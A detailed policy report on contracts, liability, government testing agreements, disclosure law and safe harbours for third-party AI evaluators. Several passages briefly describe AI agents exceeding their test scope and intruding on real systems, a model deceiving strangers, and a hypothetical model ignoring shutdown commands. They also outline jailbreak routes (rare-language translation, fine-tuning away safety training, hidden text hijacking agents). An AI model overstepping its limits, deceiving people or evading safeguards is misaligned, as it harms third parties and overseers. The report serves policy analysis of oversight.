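| Indemnity from the developer, but the exception applies | $2.5 million | $1 million | $500,000 |

The exception in the last version is broader than it looks. If the plan says the test environment is offline and it turns out to be online, the developer will say that the firm broke the plan, and the firm would lose its indemnity in the kind of accident that happened at Irregular. A better exception would cover only deliberate or grossly careless breaches. The developer might fairly object that this gives the firm too little reason to check its settings. A modest deductible, say the first $50,000 of any claim, would meet that objection without bankrupting the firm.

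In every row the developer pays most of the claim because the evaluator can't. An unlimited indemnity from a small evaluator therefore protects the developer much less than it appears to. The claim is more than thirteen times the fee, and no evaluator could cover that risk out of its ordinary profits.

### What is public about the real terms

Anthropic, OpenAI, Irregular and UK AISI published accounts of these incidents, but the accounts include no indemnity, liability cap or insurance limit, and neither do OpenAI's contract excerpts. Outsiders can't tell whether Irregular would have to repay its clients, whether the clients would have to protect Irregular, or whether the contracts cover this kind of accident at all.

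Insurance is just as obscure and may not cover much. Professional liability policies often exclude obligations a firm has only because of a contract, which could include its indemnity to a developer. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies.

The amount an insurer pays can depend on how many incidents it counts, because liability policies commonly treat claims with one cause as a single claim. With a limit of $5 million per incident, three victims who had each lost $4 million would get $5 million between them if the insurer counted one incident, and up to $12 million if it counted three and the policy had no lower yearly limit. Irregular wrote that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario and that the disclosures were "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a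 computer scientist at the University of Surrey, disagreed, telling The Record that a shared cause doesn't turn several incidents into one. Anthropic wrote that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. A victim's lawyer would want to contest Irregular's description, though there is no sign that Irregular chose its words with insurance in mind.

### Duties to report

The public learned of these incidents largely because companies chose to disclose them. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the three state laws that require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents": California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The laws define the term identically, using four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, starting at bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its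 own developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena concluded that the laws arguably didn't require OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face attack. The Irregular incidents seem to fit the reporting requirement even less well, because the models used an open connection and mostly believed what their developers had told them. Mythos 5 deceived strangers in UK AISI's test, but not Anthropic. The duty to report also falls on developers, so it wouldn't apply to an evaluator that discovers an incident. When a report is due, it needs little more than a date and a brief summary.

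Data-breach laws leave a different gap because they generally require a company that holds personal data to warn the affected people after it discovers a breach, and at least two of Anthropic's victims had discovered nothing. Whether their customers would be warned depended on Anthropic deciding to search its records and contact the companies. According to SBS, the European Commission said that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed it about the incidents.

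Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report unexpected or dangerous behaviour before it causes mass harm, sending a short notice first and details later. They would also allow companies to combine and anonymise some reports. Evaluators could put similar terms in their contracts without waiting for legislation. A clause could require whoever discovers an intrusion to notify the victim and the other party to the contract within three days, and let the evaluator publish the number of incidents without naming its clients. Such a clause would have allowed Irregular to answer The Record's question on August 7.

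### What changed in the tests

UK AISI made the most specific changes. Its staff will now have to justify internet access for each evaluation, and its cyber ranges are getting the fine-grained network controls that its other evaluations already had. It is introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and extra checks that each task can be solved within the rules. It is also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour.

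Anthropic promised broader monitoring of evaluation records and stricter checks on its vendors. It also thinks a clearer prompt about which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. That would be an easy fix, but it depends on the model following the instructions, and UK AISI's agents went beyond their scope even though the prompt listed some systems as off limits.

Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, expanded human review of what models do and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It plans to recheck fictional names continuously, document each test's setup with the client and publish a white paper on safe testing. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that a testing firm should have solved the monitoring problem before selling the service. Woodward complained that the plan had no dates, no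 named people in charge and no way for outsiders to check progress.

Irregular argues that some tests still need the internet, because real attackers use it and a sealed test could make a model look safer than it is. This is a serious objection to banning internet access completely. But UK AISI gave agents internet access in its tests partly so that they could download tools, and a short list of approved download sites would have met that need with far less risk.

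A signed record of the test setup would help with liability as well as safety. If Anthropic and Irregular had both signed a page stating whether the environment was online, one of them would probably have noticed the mistake. If neither had, a court could at least see who had departed from the agreement. OpenAI promised to review its own arrangements with outside testers, covering scope, internet access, isolation, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and incident notification, but its published list does not include who pays for any damage.

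## Government institutes in the UK and the US

UK AISI, whose July tests reached real systems, and its American counterpart, CAISI, evaluate unreleased models much as METR and Apollo do. Although both are government bodies, neither can compel a developer to hand over a model, and neither appears to have published the agreements under which developers do so.

### Access by consent

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No statute created it or entitles it to test anything. In November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that governments and AI companies had agreed to work together to test models before release, but nobody published the details. In spring 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Developers have since become more willing. According to eWeek's *UK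 Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that the institute already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment.

The British government has published general memoranda of understanding with all three companies. These are not legally binding and mostly concern things like using AI in public services. They mention work with the institute only in broad terms, so they don't specify who owns a test result or who can publish it.

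CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it reached its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, which NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government* reports that each company's memorandum set out how the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release.

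In May 2026 NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI also renegotiated its older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships now "reflect updated MOUs", but did not say what had changed.

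A few terms are public. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), the May agreements allow testing before and after release, and developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

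### Publishing results about a named model

UK AISI withheld the models' names in its early results. In May 2024 it published tests of five publicly available models, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Later that year, the UK and US institutes named the models in two joint reports. The first, in November, covered an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and appeared four weeks after Anthropic released the model. The second, in December, covered OpenAI's o1 and appeared about two weeks after its release. The Sonnet report included the unfavourable finding that publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most of the US institute's tests. UK AISI's account of its July 2026 incident also named the two models responsible and gave the number of unsanctioned actions each took.

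Developers almost certainly see the institutes' findings before the public does. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* reported in 2024 that the American institute planned to work with the British one when giving the two companies safety feedback. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits testing by both institutes with concrete improvements to its systems, which OpenAI could hardly have made without seeing the results.

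It is much less clear whether developers can block a report. UK AISI told OpenAI about the July incident one day before it told the public, which looks like notice rather than a request for approval. But that report described the institute's own accident, and an evaluation of an unreleased model may follow different rules. The institutes published the Sonnet and o1 reports after the models were released, so those reports don't show whether the institutes could have published earlier. METR tells its readers when a developer holds a veto over a report, but the institutes don't appear to have said whether developers hold one over theirs.

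CAISI doesn't need a developer's permission to test a model that anyone can download. NIST lists published assessments of two such Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI's public records on Chinese and American models may therefore not be directly comparable, because an American developer may have negotiated some control over what CAISI publishes, while CAISI didn't need any agreement from DeepSeek or Z.ai.

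The government, as well as the developer, can stop a government evaluator from publishing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials told CAISI in June to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented a new executive order. The pause was apparently either partial or short, because CAISI has published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out only on June 16.

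### What a federal agreement can contain

US agencies often work with companies under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a kind of contract Congress created in the 1980s to help federal laboratories share technology. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but can't give the company money. CAISI has a CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit. It is not publicly known whether CAISI's agreements with developers are CRADAs or include them.

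The CRADA statute bars the agency from disclosing trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it gets from its partner company. It also lets the agency withhold, for up to five years, information that the joint research produces, if that information would have been confidential had it come from the company. Suppose CAISI finds on June 1, 2026 that an unreleased model ignores shutdown commands under certain conditions. If the work fell under a CRADA and the finding counted as commercial information, CAISI could lawfully keep it from the public until June 2031. CAISI could also choose to publish the finding, because the five-year protection is optional.

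The statute leaves publication review to the parties. The National Institutes of Health's model CRADA gives each side 30 days to review the other's manuscripts for confidential information, and either side can request another 30 days to file a patent application. These terms are closer to a right to be notified of a publication than a right to approve it.

The same model agreement requires the company to indemnify the government against losses from the company's use of the results. Federal agencies generally can't offer an open-ended indemnity in return, because the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids them to commit money that Congress has not appropriated. A developer that lends CAISI an AI model without safeguards therefore can't expect CAISI to promise to cover its losses if a test goes wrong. British departments can grant indemnities, but they normally have to notify Parliament of large ones.

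NIST has published one template for AI testing, the *ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) Data Transfer Agreement*. It shows what terms a federal agency is willing to propose when it writes the first draft. It may differ a great deal from the agreements CAISI has signed, because it is not a CRADA and it covers exploratory research on chatbots that perform tasks such as planning meals and run on the developer's own servers.

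| Subject | OpenAI's published supplier clauses | NIST's template |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the model's outputs | Confidential if the model is unreleased | Non-proprietary |
| Who decides on publication | OpenAI, in writing | NIST, at its discretion |
| Staff reports to Congress or an inspector general | Not mentioned | Existing rights continue |
| If the developer withdraws | Not mentioned | NIST may keep using outputs it already has |
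| Harm to outsiders | Not mentioned | Federal liability statutes apply, with no indemnity |

Either side can end the agreement with 30 days' notice, but a developer can't take back results it dislikes by doing so. In METR's four-company pilot, by contrast, a company could withdraw before approving any of its information for publication. NIST must delete the developer's proprietary software and credentials within 60 days of the project's end, except for one copy kept to prove compliance.

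The template lets NIST publish anonymised logs and results, along with its own analysis of them. It doesn't forbid NIST to name a chatbot, but it seems to leave that choice mainly to the developer. A separate clause lets a developer say which replies in a NIST publication came from its chatbot, which would be unnecessary if NIST planned to name every chatbot. The template also bars developers from implying that the government has endorsed their product.

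### Asking for the documents

Anyone can request US agency records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a company no longer has to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The information qualifies if the company customarily and actually keeps it private, at least where the government promised secrecy.

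That describes nearly everything a developer would tell CAISI about an unreleased model. The exemption fits CAISI's own findings less well because CAISI produced them, but the five-year protection in a CRADA would cover those findings. Agencies must usually warn a company before releasing information the company considers confidential, and the company can sue to block the release. A federal employee who discloses a trade secret without authority commits a crime.

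Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives requesters somewhat better arguments. Its exemption for commercial interests applies only if the public interest in withholding the information outweighs the public interest in disclosing it. A stronger exemption covers information that a company supplied in confidence. But in a 2006 case about an airport agreement between Derry City Council and Ryanair, a tribunal held that the terms of a negotiated contract are not information that one side supplied to the other.

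A British requester would therefore have a reasonable claim to the text of an access agreement, though probably not to the technical documents a developer gave the government under it. The government could still refuse, citing commercial interests or national security. There appears to be no published ruling on a request for UK AISI's agreements, so the outcome is uncertain.

### The American framework nobody may copy

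The best-documented American request, which had a discouraging outcome, concerns a newer arrangement. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump issued on June 2, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models.

Under the order, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Public release may come later. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is only one of the bodies consulted on the test's design. The order requires confidentiality and nondisclosure terms to protect what developers share, but it does not address publication of the government's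 findings.

The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. But ten days later, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, which had ninety minutes to comply and suspended two models worldwide. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, but a developer deciding whether to volunteer would surely remember them.

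The administration finished the framework by August but declined to publish it, although the framework, unlike the benchmarks and the threshold, was not classified. An official quoted by The Next Web said that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone".

Outsiders know about the framework mainly from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that it covers only closed models, and that the government would keep them in high-security environments and log who used them. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported a month later that companies had seen the final text at a meeting but could not scan or photograph it, so they were relying on memory. One source summarised the text's definition of a frontier model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The text also had no process for publicly reporting incidents that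 models cause before release, such as the Hugging Face attack.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework and related records from four government bodies on August 7 and sued on September 1. The government first produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these pages revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of records.

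On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The refusal, also reported in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, came despite an agreement between the two sides in September. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) had asked for any parts of the records that the government could separate and release, but the government replied that there were none.

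| Withheld record | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity information-sharing law, internal deliberation and related privileges |
| A May draft of an executive order | 7 | Internal deliberation and related privileges |
| 28 messages naming trusted partners to AI labs | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, commercial confidentiality |

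The commercial ground for the 28 messages is plausible. The government says it drew the partners' names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted, and courts readily treat customer lists as commercial information.

The grounds for withholding the framework look weaker. FOIA's national security exemption covers only properly classified records, and officials had described the framework as unclassified. Agencies can classify a record after someone requests it, but only under stricter conditions, and companies had already seen this one. The exemption for internal deliberation mainly protects advice given before a decision, while the framework is a finished policy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also commented on a draft. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court held that some documents outsiders had sent to an agency to advance their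 own interests did not count as internal. The government also invokes the privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents and may be its best argument. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims.

The refusal took 84 days, which is quick by current standards. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that a simple request to the Department of Education took 171 days on average. Even a fast answer may come too late if developers release new models every few weeks. Protect Democracy's request would not have produced CAISI's own agreements, because it went to a different branch of the Commerce Department. No one appears to have reported a request for those agreements.

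### The institutes' own advice on disclosure

UK AISI and CAISI belong to an international network of government institutes that publishes guidance for evaluators. ISED, Canada's industry department, published the Canadian institute's contribution, *What information should AI evaluators share?* UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as a case for maximum transparency combined with "selective disclosure".

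The Canadian institute wants evaluators to at least explain a test's purpose and method, identify the exact model and settings, report uncertainty and declare conflicts of interest. In its example of uncertainty, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly could plausibly score anywhere from 74% to 89% on similar questions, so a rival that scores 87% might not be better. Readers can't see this uncertainty when a government announces only a score, or only that a model passed.

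The guidance would keep dangerous test material, jailbreak methods and many test questions from the public. Trusted bodies such as other governments could see more, and developers might need detailed findings to fix their systems.

This list of things to withhold has no category for developers' commercial secrets, which are central to the US order and to most evaluators' contracts. Under the guidance, evaluators need not say whether a developer reviewed a report or could have blocked it, but they should disclose their relationship with the developer. If UK AISI and CAISI followed that advice themselves, an obvious first step would be to publish the main terms of their access agreements.

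### Does secrecy secure access?

The argument for secrecy rests on developers' ability to refuse to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service warns that companies joining the American framework may face probing questions about model architecture, training data and red-teaming results, and that federal systems holding such details could become a target for attackers. A developer that expected its answers to leak might offer a less informative model snapshot, or none. UK AISI's access grew considerably under unpublished terms, but developers also had other reasons to cooperate, including expert testing and government goodwill.

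This is a strong argument for protecting what developers share, but a poor one for hiding the rules. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that firms left out of the briefings might not opt in because they knew too little about what they would be joining. The government could therefore lose access by keeping the terms secret.

The main argument against secrecy is that the public has to trust two parties without being able to check either. Protect Democracy argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that companies excluded from early access can't find out why. On safety, it argues that independent evaluators studying the Hugging Face attack don't know whether the government tests for that kind of failure. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that an unpublished testing regime violates the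 rule of law. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right have asked the White House to release the framework.

Governments also have their own interests in the results. A June 2026 presidential memorandum directs US national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, and CAISI has an agreement to support evaluations for federal procurement. An agency that wants to use a model has some reason to overlook its faults, or to keep a weakness secret because it is useful. There is no public evidence that either has happened, but the present terms would probably keep such evidence from becoming public.

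Private evaluators have shown that developers will tolerate more openness about terms. OpenAI published excerpts from its testing contracts and let METR and Redwood describe the scope and conditions of their investigation. The two governments could be at least as open without revealing anything about how a model works. They could publish their agreements without the technical annexes and state in each report whether the developer could have blocked its publication.

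Britain might eventually remove the main reason for secrecy by making testing compulsory. Narayan told Parliament on July 8 that legislation could be part of the government's approach, but as of August the government had announced no such requirement. eWeek notes that a law would have to define what it covers, since testing a model alone differs from testing an agent that has tools, passwords and a network connection.

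A developer that has to provide its model can't bargain for confidentiality in return. Even so, the public might not learn more from compulsory testing. British laws that let regulators demand information from companies often restrict disclosure of that information. The Enterprise Act 2002, for example, makes some unauthorised disclosures by public authorities a crime. The freedom-of-information law has an absolute exemption for anything that another law forbids officials to disclose. A testing law could therefore leave UK AISI less free to name a dangerous model than it is now, unless Parliament included a duty to publish.

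## Researchers who test without an agreement

Government institutes and private evaluators can test unreleased models because developers let them. Many other researchers open an account and test the publicly available product. They have no contractual duty of confidentiality to the developer, but the developer can close their accounts and might sue them.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to remove the threats of legal action and account suspension. A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects people who meet stated conditions from either one. Software companies have long offered safe harbours to people who look for security holes, but few extended them to people who study what a chatbot will say.

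### What seven companies allowed

Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven companies in early 2024. The terms of service for popular systems prohibited much of what safety researchers do, such as writing jailbreaks and getting a model to produce hate speech or abusive images.

| Company | Protection for good-faith research | Explained its enforcement decisions | Offered an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
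| OpenAI | Security research, and academic research on model safety | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at its sole discretion | No | No |
| Meta | Security and privacy research only, at its sole discretion | No | No |
| Cohere | No safe harbour, but it allowed stress tests if the tester reported the results | No | No |
| Google | None | Partly | No |
| Inflection | None | Partly | Yes |
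| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |

OpenAI extended its promise to cover academic safety research in January 2024, after reading a draft of the paper. This suggests that OpenAI had left such research out more because it hadn't considered the question than because it objected. The scope of the promise remained somewhat unclear.

Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withhold most of the details to protect the researchers. They describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who found that the image generator Midjourney would plagiarise existing pictures. The company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in unrefunded fees, and companies may also block the researcher's credit card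 and email address.

Midjourney's terms also warned that if users knowingly infringed intellectual property and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." A researcher who deliberately prompts the system for copies of films to show that it makes them could reasonably worry about that warning.

Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they responded by choosing less sensitive topics or sharing findings only with close contacts. Many worked on Meta's Llama 2 because they could download it and nobody could suspend them. These reports came from informal conversations with people who had gone ahead with safety research, so they can't show how many others gave up.

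### Two kinds of protection

A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules. The company waives the terms of service that would forbid the research, treats the research as authorised under computer-access law and gives up claims for bypassing its technical protections. A technical safe harbour is a promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, to offer a fair appeal if the company does penalise them, and to reinstate the accounts if the research was in good faith.

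| What happens to the researcher | Legal safe harbour | Technical safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sues | Protects | Doesn't protect |
| The developer closes the account | Doesn't protect | Protects, through appeal and reinstatement |
| Somebody else sues | The developer only confirms that the research was in good faith | Doesn't protect |
| A prosecutor brings charges | No direct protection | Doesn't protect |

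The paper's abstract describes the two promises as "indemnifying" research, but the proposed wording doesn't commit the company to pay anyone's legal costs. A company also can't waive criminal liability, and in some places it is a crime to knowingly make a model generate certain images, whatever the purpose. The legal promise could still help against a charge of unauthorised access, because a prosecutor would have to explain why the company's authorisation didn't count.

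In return, researchers would test only the systems in scope, avoid harming users or reading their data, and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The technical promise probably matters more in practice. The paper documents suspensions but no lawsuit by an AI company against a safety researcher. If a company suspended a graduate student's account halfway through a four-week study of whether its chatbot helps stalkers, a legal safe harbour would protect the student from a lawsuit but wouldn't let them finish the study. Longpre and colleagues suggest a 30-day appeal, but the company might update the model before the student got the account back, and the student would then have to start again.

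### What a company could sue for

The company's most obvious claim is breach of contract, since the researcher accepted the terms and then broke them. But the company would usually have to prove a loss to win much money, and a few thousand prompts from a paying customer cause very little loss.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is more frightening because violating it can also bring criminal charges. The Supreme Court's narrow reading in *Van Buren* helps researchers, since someone who tries a jailbreak from their own account is using access the company gave them. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal trial court had already held that academics would not violate the Act by creating fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination, even though the sites' terms forbade it.

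Researchers take a bigger risk if they return after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court found that a company had broken the Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses. An AI developer could argue that a banned researcher who opens a second account is doing something similar. The developer would normally also have to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year, but the cost of investigating the access can count, and a large company can spend that much quickly.

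The Department of Justice's 2022 policy on good-faith security research doesn't remove this risk, because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs. It also covers only people who access a computer "solely" to test, investigate or fix a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

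Longpre and colleagues also worried about section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. According to the Federal Register (2024), applicants must show that the ban will more likely than not interfere with lawful uses during the next three years.

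Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI, and supporters asked to extend it to other harmful outputs. NTIA (2024), the US telecommunications agency, backed an exemption. The Librarian refused in October 2024, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) accepts that the research is valuable and probably doesn't infringe copyright, but concludes that section 1201 isn't what stops it. The Register considered three barriers:

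1. Accounts. A login system does control access, and hacking one could break the rule. But a banned researcher who opens a new account still enters a valid password, and most trial courts have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention.

2. Rate limits, which cap how fast a user can send prompts. They ask the user to wait, and don't require a key or code. A researcher who adds delays between prompts is complying with the limit.

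3. Guardrails. An almost unlimited range of prompts gets past them in ordinary use, so they don't lock anything. The system processes a jailbreak like any other prompt.

The Register concluded that the researchers' real problem was the companies' control of their own platforms, and quoted Longpre and colleagues' statement that legal safe harbours don't prevent suspensions. This was a fair reading of the paper, although supporters of the exemption had cited it in arguing their case.

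The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* argues that the refusal is useful because researchers threatened under section 1201 can now cite it. But a court could disagree with the Register, and the reasoning doesn't cover someone who breaks encryption to study a model. It also doesn't protect researchers from claims under the CFAA or contract law, which they could still face for opening the second account that section 1201 seems to allow.

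The next round is under way, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* lists ten classes of proposed exemptions, with first comments due on December 7, 2026. An exemption for AI research would add little unless its supporters could identify a technique that section 1201 prohibits.

### Reporting a flaw

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour. Nearly a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, although many companies had promised the White House in 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

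Researchers also lacked an agreed way to report what they found. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, describes an October 2024 workshop at which Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, compared AI research with testing software for security holes. Software testers have rules about whom to tell and when, but Carlini's procedure for AI flaws was to write a paper and post it online. If a flaw is in a model that hundreds of other companies have built into their products, it isn't clear who should hear about it first.

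To address this problem, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) proposes a standard report form, disclosure programmes that accept all kinds of AI flaws and include legal safe harbours, and a shared system for sending reports to every company affected. A shared system would help because a jailbreak that works on one developer's model often works on another's. Telling only the first developer leaves the second exposed, and publishing the jailbreak right away exposes both.

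### What the companies promise now

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bug bounty for safety problems. The program pays for attacks such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles through occasional private campaigns that researchers must apply to join. On its general disclosure page, OpenAI makes no promise about lawsuits and refers readers to its bug bounty page for detailed rules.

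SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the original rules of OpenAI's security bounty required researchers to keep vulnerabilities confidential until OpenAI authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. SecurityWeek reports that the safety bounty follows the security bounty's rules, with some additions. If OpenAI has kept the confidentiality rule, someone who reports a hijacked agent may have to wait for permission to warn the agent's users.

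In its bug bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic still reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher acted in good faith, wording that Longpre and colleagues criticised two years earlier. Anthropic now adds that it will generally presume good faith if the researcher follows the policy. It promises not to sue over research that it judges to qualify. But the policy puts jailbreaks and harmful content out of scope and gives an email address for reporting them, so the promise doesn't clearly cover the people who find them. The policy also requires researchers to test for the "sole purpose" of finding vulnerabilities and reporting them to Anthropic, so an academic who also wants to publish might not qualify.

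The policy says that Anthropic fully supports public disclosure and asks only to coordinate the timing, but the next sentence tells researchers to disclose nothing, not even that a vulnerability exists, until Anthropic confirms in writing. The policy sets no deadline of its own for that confirmation. Anthropic may well answer quickly, but a researcher who needs the safe harbour has given it something close to a right to approve disclosure.

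HackerOne published a broader model, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, in January 2026. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith AI research from its terms of service and promises not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections. The definition of good-faith research covers any "unintended outcome" as well as security flaws, so a study of bias would qualify. Someone who withholds findings until paid, or copies the system to build a competing product, might not qualify.

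The statement doesn't mention account suspension, so a company could comply with it fully and still close a researcher's account. It also doesn't specify who decides what counts as good faith. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the guidance that accompanies the statement, says that the company shouldn't decide alone and can't withdraw protection afterwards. Those principles would protect researchers better if the statement itself included them.

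Companies also have to opt in to the new safe harbour, and Anthropic's May policy, which HackerOne hosts, doesn't mention it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) called for government action, but no American statute appears to protect AI research in general from lawsuits or suspensions. Researchers therefore have to read each company's promises, which the company can usually change.

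### Would bad actors claim protection?

The main objection to a safe harbour is that someone who wants instructions for a weapon could pretend to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues have three replies.

The first argument is that protection depends on conduct, which a court or company can examine afterwards. Somebody who extracts dangerous instructions and sells them has broken the rules and can't use the safe harbour. This argument works well for lawsuits, which always come after the conduct. It is weaker for leaving accounts open, because the model may already have given the instructions by the time anyone checks.

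The second reply is registration, in which researchers would tell the company in advance who they are, which account they will use, what sensitive topics they will test and for how long. If the company's filters flagged an account, staff would look for a matching registration. They could suspend an unregistered account as they do now. For a registered one, they would check that the researcher belonged to a recognised institution, had kept to the plan and had followed the disclosure rules. If they still had concerns, they could suspend the account and contact the researcher's supervisor.

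This would stop most impostors, but it might also have excluded Southen, an artist without a research institution. Registration also gives the company advance notice of what will be tested, and a company that wanted a good result could quietly improve the model's answers on that topic. Longpre and colleagues would reduce the company's role by letting universities and nonprofits approve researchers and take responsibility for misuse. Meta has used the University of Michigan in a similar way for research on its social media data.

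Their third reply is independent review of suspensions. A reviewer could ask the researcher's department whether it stands by the work, and few criminals could get a department to vouch for them. The review would also protect researchers from a company that calls embarrassing work misuse. But the company would have to accept a decision it disliked, and neither OpenAI's disclosure page nor Anthropic's bounty policy offers that.

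The objection is strongest for a few subjects, such as biological weapons, where one correct answer could do great harm. It seems reasonable to require registration or an invited programme for those. The objection is much weaker for bias, plagiarism or dishonesty, because a fake researcher gains little from a chatbot's biased advice. Longpre and colleagues want one safe harbour for everything the usage policies prohibit. A safe harbour that left out the most dangerous subjects would still protect most of the research they describe, and companies would have less reason to refuse it.

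### Freedom without access

A researcher with an ordinary account can publish an unflattering result the same day, while OpenAI's hired testers need written approval. Independent researchers have used this freedom to show, for example, that translating a request into a less common language could get past GPT-4's safeguards, and that customers could remove a model's safety training by retraining it through the developer's service.

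Researchers without an agreement usually can't test a model before release, see its raw reasoning or read the developer's own results. Even the released product can be hard to study. Academic researchers told the Copyright Office that companies change models during a study without announcing it, and sometimes don't disclose which model a product uses. When a chatbot refuses a request, outsiders often can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or a separate filter, so they can't easily determine which part of the system would fail under a better attack.

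Some programmes give researchers a little more access in exchange for some of their freedom. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a programme that gave participants early access to an unreleased safeguard and offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. OpenAI selects members for a network of outside testers, and CyberScoop reports that some may work as little as five to ten hours a year. Longpre and colleagues heard that personal connections helped people get into such programmes and some applicants never received an answer.

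Researchers who test without an agreement have to wait until a product is released, so by the time they can show that it is unsafe, customers are already using it.

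## Terms set by law: the EU and American proposals

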